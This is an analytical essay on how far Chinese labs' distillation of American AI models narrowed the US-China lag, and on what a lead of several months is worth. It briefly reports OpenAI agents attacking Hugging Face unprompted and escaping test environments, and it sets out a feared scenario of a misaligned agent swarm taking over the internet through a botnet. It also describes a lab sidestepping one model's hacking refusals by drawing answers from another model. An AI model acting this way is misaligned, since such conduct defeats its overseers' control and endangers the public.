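Some of the reported exchanges took place too late to have helped train particular models. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max on 19 May 2026, so most of the 151 million exchanges counted between May and July came too late for it. They could have helped train Qwen4-Max, which came out in November. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July can't have helped train V4, which came out in April. The only public total for DeepSeek from before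 then is the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February report. The campaign OpenAI described peaked after Moonshot had announced Kimi K3, but the reasoning it collected could have been used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The government's claim about R1, the DeepSeek model that shook the stock market, has the same problem. According to SecureWorld, the agencies said that distillation had been used to train V3 and R1, and that its targets included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before any of those three existed. Of the models on the list, apparently only some versions of GPT-4 were available in time. The agencies may have been including later updates of V3 and R1, but even then the list is poor evidence that distillation produced the original R1.

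The agencies said that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which is possible but hard to check. The few weeks between the two models' releases were enough time to collect data for post-training. But Anthropic's September report says that Moonshot sent most of the forwarded requests to Opus models, and the only attempt to distill Fable 5 that it describes was by Z.ai. The agencies may have had information that Anthropic chose not to publish.

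The MiniMax case links collected answers to a model more closely. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign to collect Claude's answers while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could follow the process from data collection to launch. But Anthropic didn't report how the model would have performed without those answers.

Z.ai may also have used distillation to make GLM-5.3 better at hacking. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers built hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws before releasing the model. They collected solutions from another American company's best model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. They had first tried Fable 5, but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). This is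 consistent with a large gain from distillation, but Z.ai could also have trained GLM-5.3 on the same exercises by reinforcement learning, using the model's own attempts.

Anthropic's own experiments show that distillation can bring large improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so a substantial gain is plausible for a developer that chose and used its data well. The experiments don't show how much Alibaba or Moonshot gained, and, as EconoTimes notes, the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole. A Chinese developer could measure its gain directly by training the same model with and without the answers it collected. Anthropic could attempt something similar with its records of the exchanges and a published Chinese base model, but it would have to guess which answers the developer had kept.

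## How much of the catch-up distillation explains

The contribution of distillation is the difference between China's measured lag, which averaged 6.2 months from May 2025 to August 2026, and the lag it would have had if its developers had never been able to train on American models' outputs. Nobody can observe that second lag. Distillation is a minor help if it would have been seven months, but accounts for much of China's position if it would have been 12.

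### Why the capability curves can't settle it

Distillation is only one way Chinese developers benefit from the United States. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China produces at home from what it gets from the United States. Besides distillation, the latter includes smuggled chips, purchased training exercises, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as working tools. A Chinese engineer who asks Claude to fix a training program benefits from an American model without distilling it, so a complete ban on American AI in China would remove more than distillation.

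Without access to American models, Chinese developers would also have looked for other sources of data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, points out that American laboratories pay human experts, through companies such as Scale and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese laboratories could do the same, but buying a model's answers is much cheaper. Xu (2026), who visited the laboratories, reports in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* that China has no comparable data industry, and that one team had tried Chinese vendors and found the quality poor. Xu expects such an industry to appear if developers need it. Suddenly losing access would therefore hurt developers more than never having had it, because without it they would have built up other sources of data years ago.

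The history of the gap is consistent with almost any estimate of how much distillation contributes. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, shows the gap on the ECI falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November 2025. SCSP warns that benchmark data alone can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation. The lag has had no clear trend since 2025, which could equally mean that distillation contributes little or that it has offset a growing American advantage in chips.

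### What the two sides believe

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The agencies' September advisory likewise called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed the official's claim, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The claim is also imprecise, because the lag in months did not shrink between May 2025 and August 2026. The question is therefore how Chinese developers kept pace with several times less compute.

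Outsiders can hardly measure how much capability a distillation campaign adds. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* concedes this, even though it argues for sanctions on the companies involved.

In February 2026 Lambert wrote in Interconnects that distillation can greatly improve a skill for which a developer has no training process of its own. He did not consider it crucial to Chinese post-training, and doubted that anyone could express its effect as a number of months. His later essay *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes how a developer might use it to improve at CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. The developer collects problems, gets a frontier model's solutions and trains its own model on them. This gives the model a start, but the developer still has to generate and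 filter more data and run a great deal of reinforcement learning. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability.

The Zyphra developer goes further and thinks that losing access wouldn't hamper Chinese laboratories much. DeepSeek showed in its original R1 paper that a pre-trained model could learn to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without examples to imitate, though the process was less efficient and the resulting model somewhat odd.

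Ho's estimate for Epoch AI is higher than either of these. He thinks distillation may let a developer come close to the broad abilities of frontier models with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. He calls the evidence patchy.

### What a contribution means in months

The lag model converts such estimates into time. If distillation multiplies the follower's effective efficiency by m, it shortens the lag by ln m / (c + a) years, where c and a are the growth rates of compute and efficiency. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, doubling the follower's effective efficiency shortens the lag by 0.69 / 2.49 = 0.28 years, or 3.3 months.

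| Gain in efficiency from distillation | Months saved, if efficiency grows threefold a year | Months saved, if it grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 times | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 times | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 5 times | 7.8 | 5.2 |

Ho's estimate of "several times" would put the saving in the lower half of the table, but his examples may not apply to large models. His first example is the set of small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept 86% of R1's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH but only 47% of its score on GPQA, where guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. A calculation based on MATH would therefore greatly overstate the saving. His second is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part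 of its training, so Ho treats the factor of six as an upper bound. In his third, human voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but GPT-5 mini does worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

The lag model also gives a rough upper limit on how much distillation explains. With a tenfold American advantage in compute and a three-month delay before methods spread, the model predicts a lag of 9.4 to 12.4 months, which is 3.2 to 6.2 months longer than the measured lag. With a sevenfold advantage, which is closer to the ratio of the two countries' chip supplies, the difference is 2.0 to 4.5 months. Any advantage Chinese engineers have in efficiency would explain part of that difference, leaving less for distillation to explain. Distillation could explain more than the full difference only if Chinese methods were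 otherwise worse than American ones, which is possible because American companies can run more experiments.

The most direct estimate comes from DeepSeek's researchers, who reportedly calculated in October that losing all access for distillation could increase their lag from 3–6 months to 9 months (The News International, *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts*, 2026). That implies distillation shortens the lag by 3–6 months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of 1.9 to 3.5 times at the threefold rate.

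These researchers know what goes into their models, but their figure was made public second-hand, without the method behind it. Ahmed attributes the same nine months to export controls and the crackdown on distillation combined. The starting point is also doubtful. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 likewise put its lag at three to six months, as Lawfare notes, but CAISI estimated eight. If the lag rose only from eight months to nine, distillation's contribution would be just one month. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put the lag of the whole Chinese industry at six to 18 months and blamed it mainly on a lack of computing power (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*).

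### The volume of collected text

The size of the campaigns puts some limit on how much a developer can learn from them. Anthropic counted exchanges, so the table converts its counts to tokens, using 2,000 tokens per exchange as a cautious assumption and the 10,000 to 25,000 that Interconnects assumed for programming and tool use.

| Developer and period | Exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 each | Tokens at 10,000–25,000 each |
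|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported in February | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Z.ai, June and July | 3.4 million | 7 billion | 34–85 billion |
| DeepSeek, two weeks in July | 12.1 million | 24 billion | 120–300 billion |
| MiniMax, reported in February | 13 million | 26 billion | 130–325 billion |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 46 billion | 230–575 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 0.3 trillion | 1.5–3.8 trillion |

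Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to Particle News' *Zhipu releases open source GLM 5*. Alibaba's 0.3 trillion tokens would be 1% of that, and DeepSeek's 0.3 billion about a thousandth of 1%. None of the campaigns could have replaced pre-training, in which a model learns language and most of its factual knowledge.

Post-training data sets are far smaller. Olmo 3's had 20 billion tokens, so Alibaba collected 15 times as much even on the cautious assumption, and Moonshot more than twice as much. DeepSeek's early total would be only 1.5% of it. Interconnects judged that this would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, which is probably right, since some of the exchanges only graded answers or reworded politically sensitive ones. But Ho notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1. At 25,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain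 nearly that many, so the small number of exchanges alone doesn't rule out a useful gain in one skill.

Developers can also get more training data from a small collection of answers by processing it. Reuters describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples to further train a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

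The volume of distillation is therefore too small to replace building a model, but easily large enough that it could matter in post-training. Volume alone can't establish that any model improved.

### Whether gains followed American releases

If distillation set the pace, Chinese models should improve soon after a better teacher model is released. By scaling01's count, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol launched, 37 days after Fable 5 and 49 days after Claude Opus 4.8. Seven days is too short for Moonshot to have distilled much from GPT-5.6 Sol into Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 also came out too late to affect Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, but the American agencies disagree about Kimi K3. Even if the agencies are right, Moonshot had almost certainly finished most of Kimi K3's pre-training when Fable 5 came out, so Fable 5 could have influenced only the last part of the work.

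DeepSeek's history fits the distillation hypothesis better. The company collected 12.1 million exchanges with Claude in July, and in September it released V4.1-Flash, which came sixth on the benchmark LiveBench. That was the highest position for a Chinese model since R1, according to 金融界's *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a Chinese report on Bloomberg's coverage. The model scored 81.1, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Two months is enough time to filter Claude's answers and train on them. But Bloomberg credited growing Chinese expertise and the ability to adapt models to domestic chips instead. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much of the July data the company used.

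Other cases show that access to a teacher model can do little by itself. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, but no Chinese model passed it on the ECI until Kimi K2.5, more than nine months later. OpenAI hid o3's full reasoning, which made its answers less useful for training. Still, Chinese developers could query o3 for most of a year before passing it, so they evidently lacked something besides examples to train on.

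The lag also did not shrink as the campaigns grew. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges in February 2026 and about 190 million for the spring and summer, yet the average lag was almost the same before and after Kimi K2.5's release in January. This comparison is at best suggestive, because Anthropic may have become better at detecting campaigns, and most models that could have used the summer's data came out after the lag series ended in early August.

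More fundamentally, the timing test cannot distinguish training on an American model's outputs from learning by its example. A new model shows competitors what is possible, as o1 did for reasoning, and either route would produce a better Chinese model some months later.

### Strengths, weaknesses and withheld material

Distillation should make a student model strongest in the skills its developer asked the teacher model about. Anthropic reported in February that Moonshot had targeted tool use, coding and computer vision. Kimi K3 did well in all three. But customers also pay most for these skills, so Moonshot had a strong reason to work on them itself, which makes the match weaker evidence of distillation's effect.

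The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's weakness in hacking points to distillation. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a data set built from Claude's answers would contain little about such attacks. A model trained on that data could match Claude in general programming but not in writing exploits. The British and American testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured abilities that would be hard to copy through distillation.

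The mechanism is real, as Z.ai found when it tried to use Fable 5 for hacking exercises. But it doesn't explain why Kimi K3 was also far behind on FrontierMath, since Claude doesn't refuse to do mathematics. A shortage of compute for reinforcement learning would explain both weaknesses, because hard proofs and working exploits take many long attempts to learn. Moonshot may also have given hacking a low priority, since it published no hacking results.

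Z.ai's models show that a model distilled from American ones can be good at hacking. In April the White House memo said that distilled models only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that the memo's claim was no longer consistently true, and cited GLM-5.1's skill in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 was stronger still. Z.ai delayed releasing its weights because of the risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and OpenAI's president warned that such open models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

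However, Anthropic says that Z.ai had collected solutions to hacking exercises from another American company's best model before that release. If so, GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can get around one model's refusals by distilling from another, and is one of the better examples of distillation producing a large gain in a single skill. But Lambert's *GLM-5.3*, in Interconnects, calls the model's progress "really not a distillation story" and notes that it reached the frontier of agentic coding benchmarks with about 750 billion parameters, and passed Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some of them. A model that only imitated either one would be unlikely to surpass it.

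Falling further behind on long tasks may be a sign of distillation, but any weaker model loses more ground on them, because its errors add up. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that a student model can approach its teacher's benchmark scores without learning how to recover from mistakes, so imitation should break down on long tasks. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 further behind on long attacks than on short exercises, which fits either explanation.

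The comparison of DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini has the same limitation. The two models had similar scores on public and private tests, which suggested that V4 was simply a weaker model, not one specially tuned to the public tests. But Ho describes OpenAI's mini models as distilled from larger ones. If GPT-5.4 mini was too, V4's scores resemble those of a distilled model, so they aren't evidence that DeepSeek didn't distill.

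### Resemblance between models

Some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to models learning clusters of tokens that often occur together in their training data, so a student model trained on Claude's full reasoning may also learn to call itself Claude. The introductions are evidence that Claude's text was in the training data, but not that the developer collected it or that it improved the model.

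False positives are easy to produce. The internet is now full of AI-generated text, including reasoning traces, and *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* doubts that even a company trying to remove all of it from its data could succeed. Chinese developers also distill from one another, so a model trained on another Chinese model's answers could have Claude's habits even if its developer never sent Claude a request. Style is also the easiest thing to copy, as the ChatGPT imitations of 2023 showed.

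A model may also have been distilled from another even if the two don't behave alike. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* trained student models on DeepSeek's outputs, then compared how the models handled 152 pairs of questions. One question in each pair concerned a topic sensitive in China, such as the Great Leap Forward, and the other a similar topic from elsewhere, such as the Soviet famine in Ukraine. On the core political questions, DeepSeek's treatment of the two kinds differed by 45 points on a 100-point scale. For each student, the difference was within one point of what it had been before the training. The training data contained nothing about sensitive Chinese topics, so the students learned from DeepSeek without picking up one of its most recognisable traits.

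Shared mistakes would be better evidence than shared style. A tester could take questions that both models get wrong and count how often they give the same wrong answer. Unrelated models also agree on tempting wrong answers, so the tester would need to compare that rate with the rate for pairs of models with no known connection, and ideally with the rate for the Chinese developer's own models from before the alleged distillation. Even a clear result would show only that text from one model reached the other.

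### Chinese releases since the autumn

The American defences against distillation in autumn 2026 are the closest thing to an experiment on how much it helps. Anthropic says its measures cut the amount distillers collect by 90% or more, and OpenAI closed most of the known ways to extract hidden reasoning. If distillation had been saving developers several months, those who relied on it should begin to miss their schedules.

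There are signs of this at Z.ai, where the safeguards reportedly contributed to GLM-5.5's delay. In November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, The Business Times reports. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. The American lead on the Artificial Analysis index also grew that autumn.

But the new rule on overseas chips took effect in the same period. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia processors in Indonesia, according to The News International, so the loss of those chips could also explain any delay at Moonshot. A few weeks of index scores are also weak evidence of a change in the lag, which normally varies by several months between releases.

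The loss of access was also incomplete. Faisal reports that Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models, and The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* describes a wider rush to Gemini. Experiments suggest that such a switch loses little accuracy on easy material. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on reasoning traces from three American companies' models. On school mathematics, its accuracy rose from under 1% to 52% with Gemini as the teacher, 54% with Claude and 55% with GPT. The choice of teacher mattered more on the harder MATH problems, where accuracy was 12% with Gemini and 16% with Claude, compared with 11% after training on questions and answers alone.

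The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, either. Lambert writes that open research projects have struggled to improve their data by switching to stronger teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. Chinese developers could therefore replace some of the lost answers with answers from good open-weight models, including their own.

The rush to Gemini shows that Chinese developers value distillation, but it doesn't show that they gain months from it. Alibaba's 0.3 trillion tokens would have cost between $3 million and $15 million at Fable 5's list prices, depending on the mix of input and output. A company of Alibaba's size might pay that much for a small improvement.

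### A range, by developer and by skill

Distillation has probably shortened the average Chinese lag by one to four months, so without it the lag would have been about seven to ten months instead of six. In the lag model, with efficiency growing threefold a year, this corresponds to an efficiency gain of 1.25 to 2.3 times. The lower end fits the view that developers' progress comes mostly from reinforcement learning and their own data. The upper end is within the range that DeepSeek's researchers reportedly calculated, and it leaves some of the lag model's excess to be explained by Chinese engineering. The estimate of one to four months is a judgement, not a statistical interval. A contribution near zero would be hard to reconcile with the delays at Z.ai and the experiments on student models. A contribution of six months would require distillation to account for nearly all of the excess, even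 with the largest plausible gap in compute.

Xu expects developers inside large technology companies to depend less on distillation than independent ones such as MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, because their parent companies have other data. He wrote in June that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies distilling, but in September Anthropic attributed by far the most distillation exchanges to Alibaba. Alibaba may still need them less than MiniMax does, since it has more money for chips and human experts, but the volume makes it hard to argue that Alibaba doesn't rely on the outputs of American models.

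ByteDance is the closest thing to a comparison case because its founder has reportedly banned distilling competitors' models. It is richer than the independent laboratories, yet none of its models had the top ECI score among Chinese models at any point between May 2024 and July 2026. This is consistent with the view that distillation helps, but ByteDance has also put much of its effort into video and consumer products, which the ECI doesn't measure well.

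How much distillation helps probably varies more between skills than between developers. It should help most when a developer enters a field where it has few good problems or worked examples, such as research-level physics or, in Z.ai's case, hacking. It also suits tool use, where the teacher model's records show a complete sequence of actions. The advantage shrinks once the student model succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts, which happens soonest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Even Alibaba's collection was too small to add much to the broad factual knowledge a model acquires in pre-training.

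## What a lead of several months is worth

A six-month lead is valuable only if the leader can use the time for something that would be impossible or less valuable without the lead. The claimed uses, from repairing software to slowing AI development safely, need leads of very different lengths. They also depend on how the follower catches up, because a leader can withhold its models from a developer that copies them but can't stop one that does the work independently.

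### Time to repair software

A model that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so it matters who gets it first. Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs that month as in an average month of 2025, and more than in all of that year.

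A software fix protects only the systems that install it. Browsers update themselves within days, but a hospital scanner or factory controller may run the same software for years. A three-month lead could therefore be long enough to install fixes in most browsers, but much too short to do so in most factories.

The defenders' head start ends when attackers get an equally good model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the lag on 3 December at 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. These figures measure past lags in general ability, but defenders need to know how long attackers will take to match today's best model. scaling01 projected that matching Mythos Preview's general ability would take nine to 11 months. Hacking ability may have spread sooner. Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking, and SemiAnalysis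 was already discussing GLM-5.3 on 21 August, four and a half months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview.

Publishing a model's weights permanently ends defenders' head start, because the developer can no longer refuse hacking requests, ban accounts or improve its safeguards after an attack. A closed Chinese model with the same skills might help the Chinese state, but it wouldn't equip every criminal group. Z.ai therefore gave defenders extra time when it delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights. Moonshot gave them only 11 days with Kimi K3, which an expert in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) called probably the best open-weight model. An American company could also end a head start by publishing a model's weights.

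Such a release makes only one level of ability permanently available. If the leader stays ahead, its newer models can find flaws some months before open models do, so defenders get another head start with each generation. The head start helps only if defenders can repair flaws as fast as the new models find them.

The leader can lengthen its head start by restricting access to its model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This works best against a follower that relies on distillation, because the follower has to query the model to train on its answers. A developer that makes its own training problems and trains on its own model's attempts to solve them would lose much less.

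### Military and intelligence use

Anthropic argues that a government could deploy a new AI capability in "weeks, not years", whether for targeting weapons, finding software flaws or coordinating drones. This estimate is not based on measurement, and it is more plausible for hacking, which needs little new equipment, than for weapons that soldiers must test and learn to trust. Anthropic also reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

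Slow adoption doesn't by itself make a short lead worthless, because the other side has to adopt the model too. The period in which only the leader has a capability in use is:

exclusive use = lag + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

If one country's AI is six months ahead and both countries' armed forces take two years to adopt a new model, the leader has exclusive use of it for six months. If the leader takes 12 months to adopt it and the follower takes six, the leader has no exclusive use. A government could therefore gain as much by shortening its own procurement by three months as by lengthening the national lead by three months.

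Intelligence agencies can benefit from a shorter lead than armies can, because an intruder who enters a network during a few weeks of superiority may stay there long afterwards. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. But an agency that wants to exploit a software flaw has a reason to leave it unfixed, so a government can't make full use of the same lead for both espionage and defence.

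In a longer conflict, the number of models each side can run may matter more than a few months' difference in quality. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has nine times China's computing power and could run about nine times as many AI workers. If China spent half its computing power on research and one American laboratory spent the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses. If three American laboratories each spent that amount, it would have 15 times as much left. These figures assume that a government could commandeer the country's chips, most of which serve private customers.

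Distillation is less of a threat to a model that only the military can use, because outsiders can't collect its answers. Theft is a greater threat. Parrack points out that a rival who stole the weights could eliminate most of the lead overnight, and that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against theft by a state.

### A lead as room to slow down

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies improve their models more slowly. He was convinced of this because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being asked to. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers,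 to take over the internet.

Amodei wants companies to keep training models, but to take enough time to make each one safe and to let outsiders check that they have. His plan starts with independent evaluators who have the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some such agreements are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control.

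In November, Amodei turned this plan into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include "speed limits" meant to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. He still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and wanted to keep export controls on chips while the United States sought an agreement with China.

Amodei says that coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice the American lead. Leavy (2026) argues the opposite in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that today's gap can't settle this, because the answer depends on how large the gap would be after American companies slowed down. That is especially important if they slow down without a Chinese agreement to do the same.

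A simple example shows how much depends on where the follower's progress comes from. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both sides advance at the same speed until the leader slows to half speed. A share s of the follower's progress comes from what the leader did six months earlier, through the leader's published methods or its models' answers. The follower produces the rest itself.

For the first six months, the follower doesn't slow down at all, because it is still learning from work the leader did at full speed. It makes six months of normal progress while the leader makes three, so the gap halves. Only then does the follower slow down, to a speed of 1 − s/2. It draws level t months after the slowdown began:

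t = 6 + 6 / (1 − s)

| Share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader | Gap after 12 months, in months of normal progress | Time until the follower draws level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 months |
| 25% | 0.75 | 14 months |
| 50% | 1.5 | 18 months |
| 75% | 2.25 | 30 months |
| All | 3 | never |

If a leader with a six-month lead slows to half its normal pace, a follower that progresses independently catches up within a year. A follower that depends completely on the leader stays six months behind, but the capability gap is half what it was, because the leader now makes only three months of normal progress in six months.

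The lag model suggests which row is closest to reality. It assumes that all new methods come from the leader. If efficiency grows threefold a year, those methods supply 44% of the growth in the follower's effective compute. Distillation would raise that share, and Chinese inventions would lower it. If the true share is near half, American companies could work at half speed for about a year and a half before losing a six-month lead. Amodei's extra year or two would use up most or all of that lead.

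The essay *America First* is more optimistic. It argues that if Chinese developers mainly follow public American models, slowing those models alone might slow progress everywhere, and no treaty would be necessary. The essay admits that this is speculation and calls for someone to measure how much of each foreign release depends on American ones. It also suggests that companies could release new capabilities more slowly while continuing to advance in private. That would preserve the lead better than a real slowdown, but it wouldn't address Amodei's main fear, which is what AI does inside the laboratories. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped from test environments.

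Cutting off distillation would put Chinese developers further behind, but their remaining progress would depend less on the pace of American developers. The American lead would therefore be longer at the start of a slowdown but shrink faster during it.

The table also assumes that an independent follower could match the leader's normal speed. Parrack doubts this. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and that, at equal capability, this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The speed gain is smaller than the compute advantage because not all the extra researchers and experiments speed up the work. By the same relationship, an American laboratory that used only twice as much compute for research as its rival would still be about 1.4 times as fast, and would have more than 40% of its compute left for safety, security and customers.

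If Parrack is right, a Chinese developer working without American help would advance at 53% of the American speed. If American developers then slowed to half speed, their lead would shrink by only about a third of a month each year. But Chinese and American scores rose at nearly the same rate from 2025 to mid-2026. Either Chinese developers got almost half their speed from following American ones, or extra compute adds less speed than Parrack thinks. The first explanation is consistent with the lag model's 44%, although both figures depend on rough assumptions.

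Pacing may also use up less of the lead than it appears to. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026, and that a more careful company might have avoided some of this delay. Many safety measures also don't require slowing to anywhere near half speed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would cost perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. If that meant 2% less effective compute, it would shorten the lead in the lag model by three days.

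### Whether AI research widens the lead

A short lead would be worth much more if AI greatly accelerated AI research, because the company with the best model would also have the best tool for building the next one. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when each model helps to build a better successor.

If progress accelerates, a lead of the same length can be worth more each year because the gap in capability widens. Suppose the American frontier gains 14 points on the ECI in one year, 28 in the next and 56 in the year after that, while China follows the same curve six months later. The lag stays at six months, but the typical gap grows from about 7 points to 14 and then 28.

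The lag itself can grow only if the leader has an advantage that the follower can't reproduce six months later. Anthropic argues that compute is such an advantage. A company with more chips can test more ideas and run more automated researchers, and the methods they find make its chips more productive. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that the crucial acceleration will come in 2027 and 2028, while Chinese chipmakers are still behind.

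The strongest version of this argument holds that a model could pass some threshold and become vastly superhuman within weeks or hours. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that this would give either country a decisive advantage, because China is not years behind. But if the jump took weeks, a six-month lead would be ample, so the argument depends on whether such a jump is possible.

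The evidence of acceleration is mixed. Amodei says that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, also calls recursive self-improvement a major factor in his laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) traces the remarks to the Financial Times.

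Such remarks are weaker evidence than a measured trend. AI could do a growing share of the research while the remaining problems get harder, leaving the overall rate of progress unchanged. A company can also release models more often by improving each one less.

In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said that nothing OpenAI or Anthropic had published was strong evidence of imminent, self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress. He was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's programming agent, had been doubling every month. He took this as a sign that they found Codex valuable, but noted that some of them might have just switched to it from ChatGPT. Spending that doubles monthly grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend can't last long. It also reflects how much researchers use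 AI, not how much faster they discover things.

A widening American lead would be further evidence, but the lead showed no trend up to August 2026, and its growth in the autumn has several other possible causes.

Chinese developers can also speed up their research with some of the same AI tools. Their engineers use Claude for programming, and open-weight models are now good enough for much research work. The lead should therefore widen most if American companies reserve their best models for their own researchers. Competitors would then find it harder to benefit from those models, but the companies would lose revenue that pays for chips.

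### Cheap and widely used models

Most customers don't need the frontier model. SemiAnalysis wrote in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had raised Anthropic's revenue to an annual rate of more than $65 billion. It thought nobody used DeepSeek-R1, which had been more famous, for economically valuable work. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The figures come from different months, so they show large demand for open models but don't establish that it has overtaken demand for OpenAI's.

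If open models remain good enough and much cheaper, leading companies may be able to charge a premium for each new model only until an open one can do the same work. Distillation makes this more damaging, because the follower avoids part of the cost of research and takes revenue that would have paid for the leader's next advance. A follower that relies on distillation would eventually suffer too if the leader could no longer afford research.

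Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, replies that running an open model costs money, even though downloading it is free. At its launch, Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30. Kimi K3's price advantage on output disappears if it needs twice as many tokens to reach the same answer, and Thompson reports that it uses significantly more than Sol. Customers want a correct answer or a working program, so they learn little from the price per token, and a low price doesn't help them with work that only the best model can do.

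A lead of several months may not secure influence abroad. Anthropic considers the intelligence of models the most important part of the competition, but concedes that China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad. Countries that build their software around Chinese models may keep using them, and a six-month American lead wouldn't necessarily persuade them to switch.

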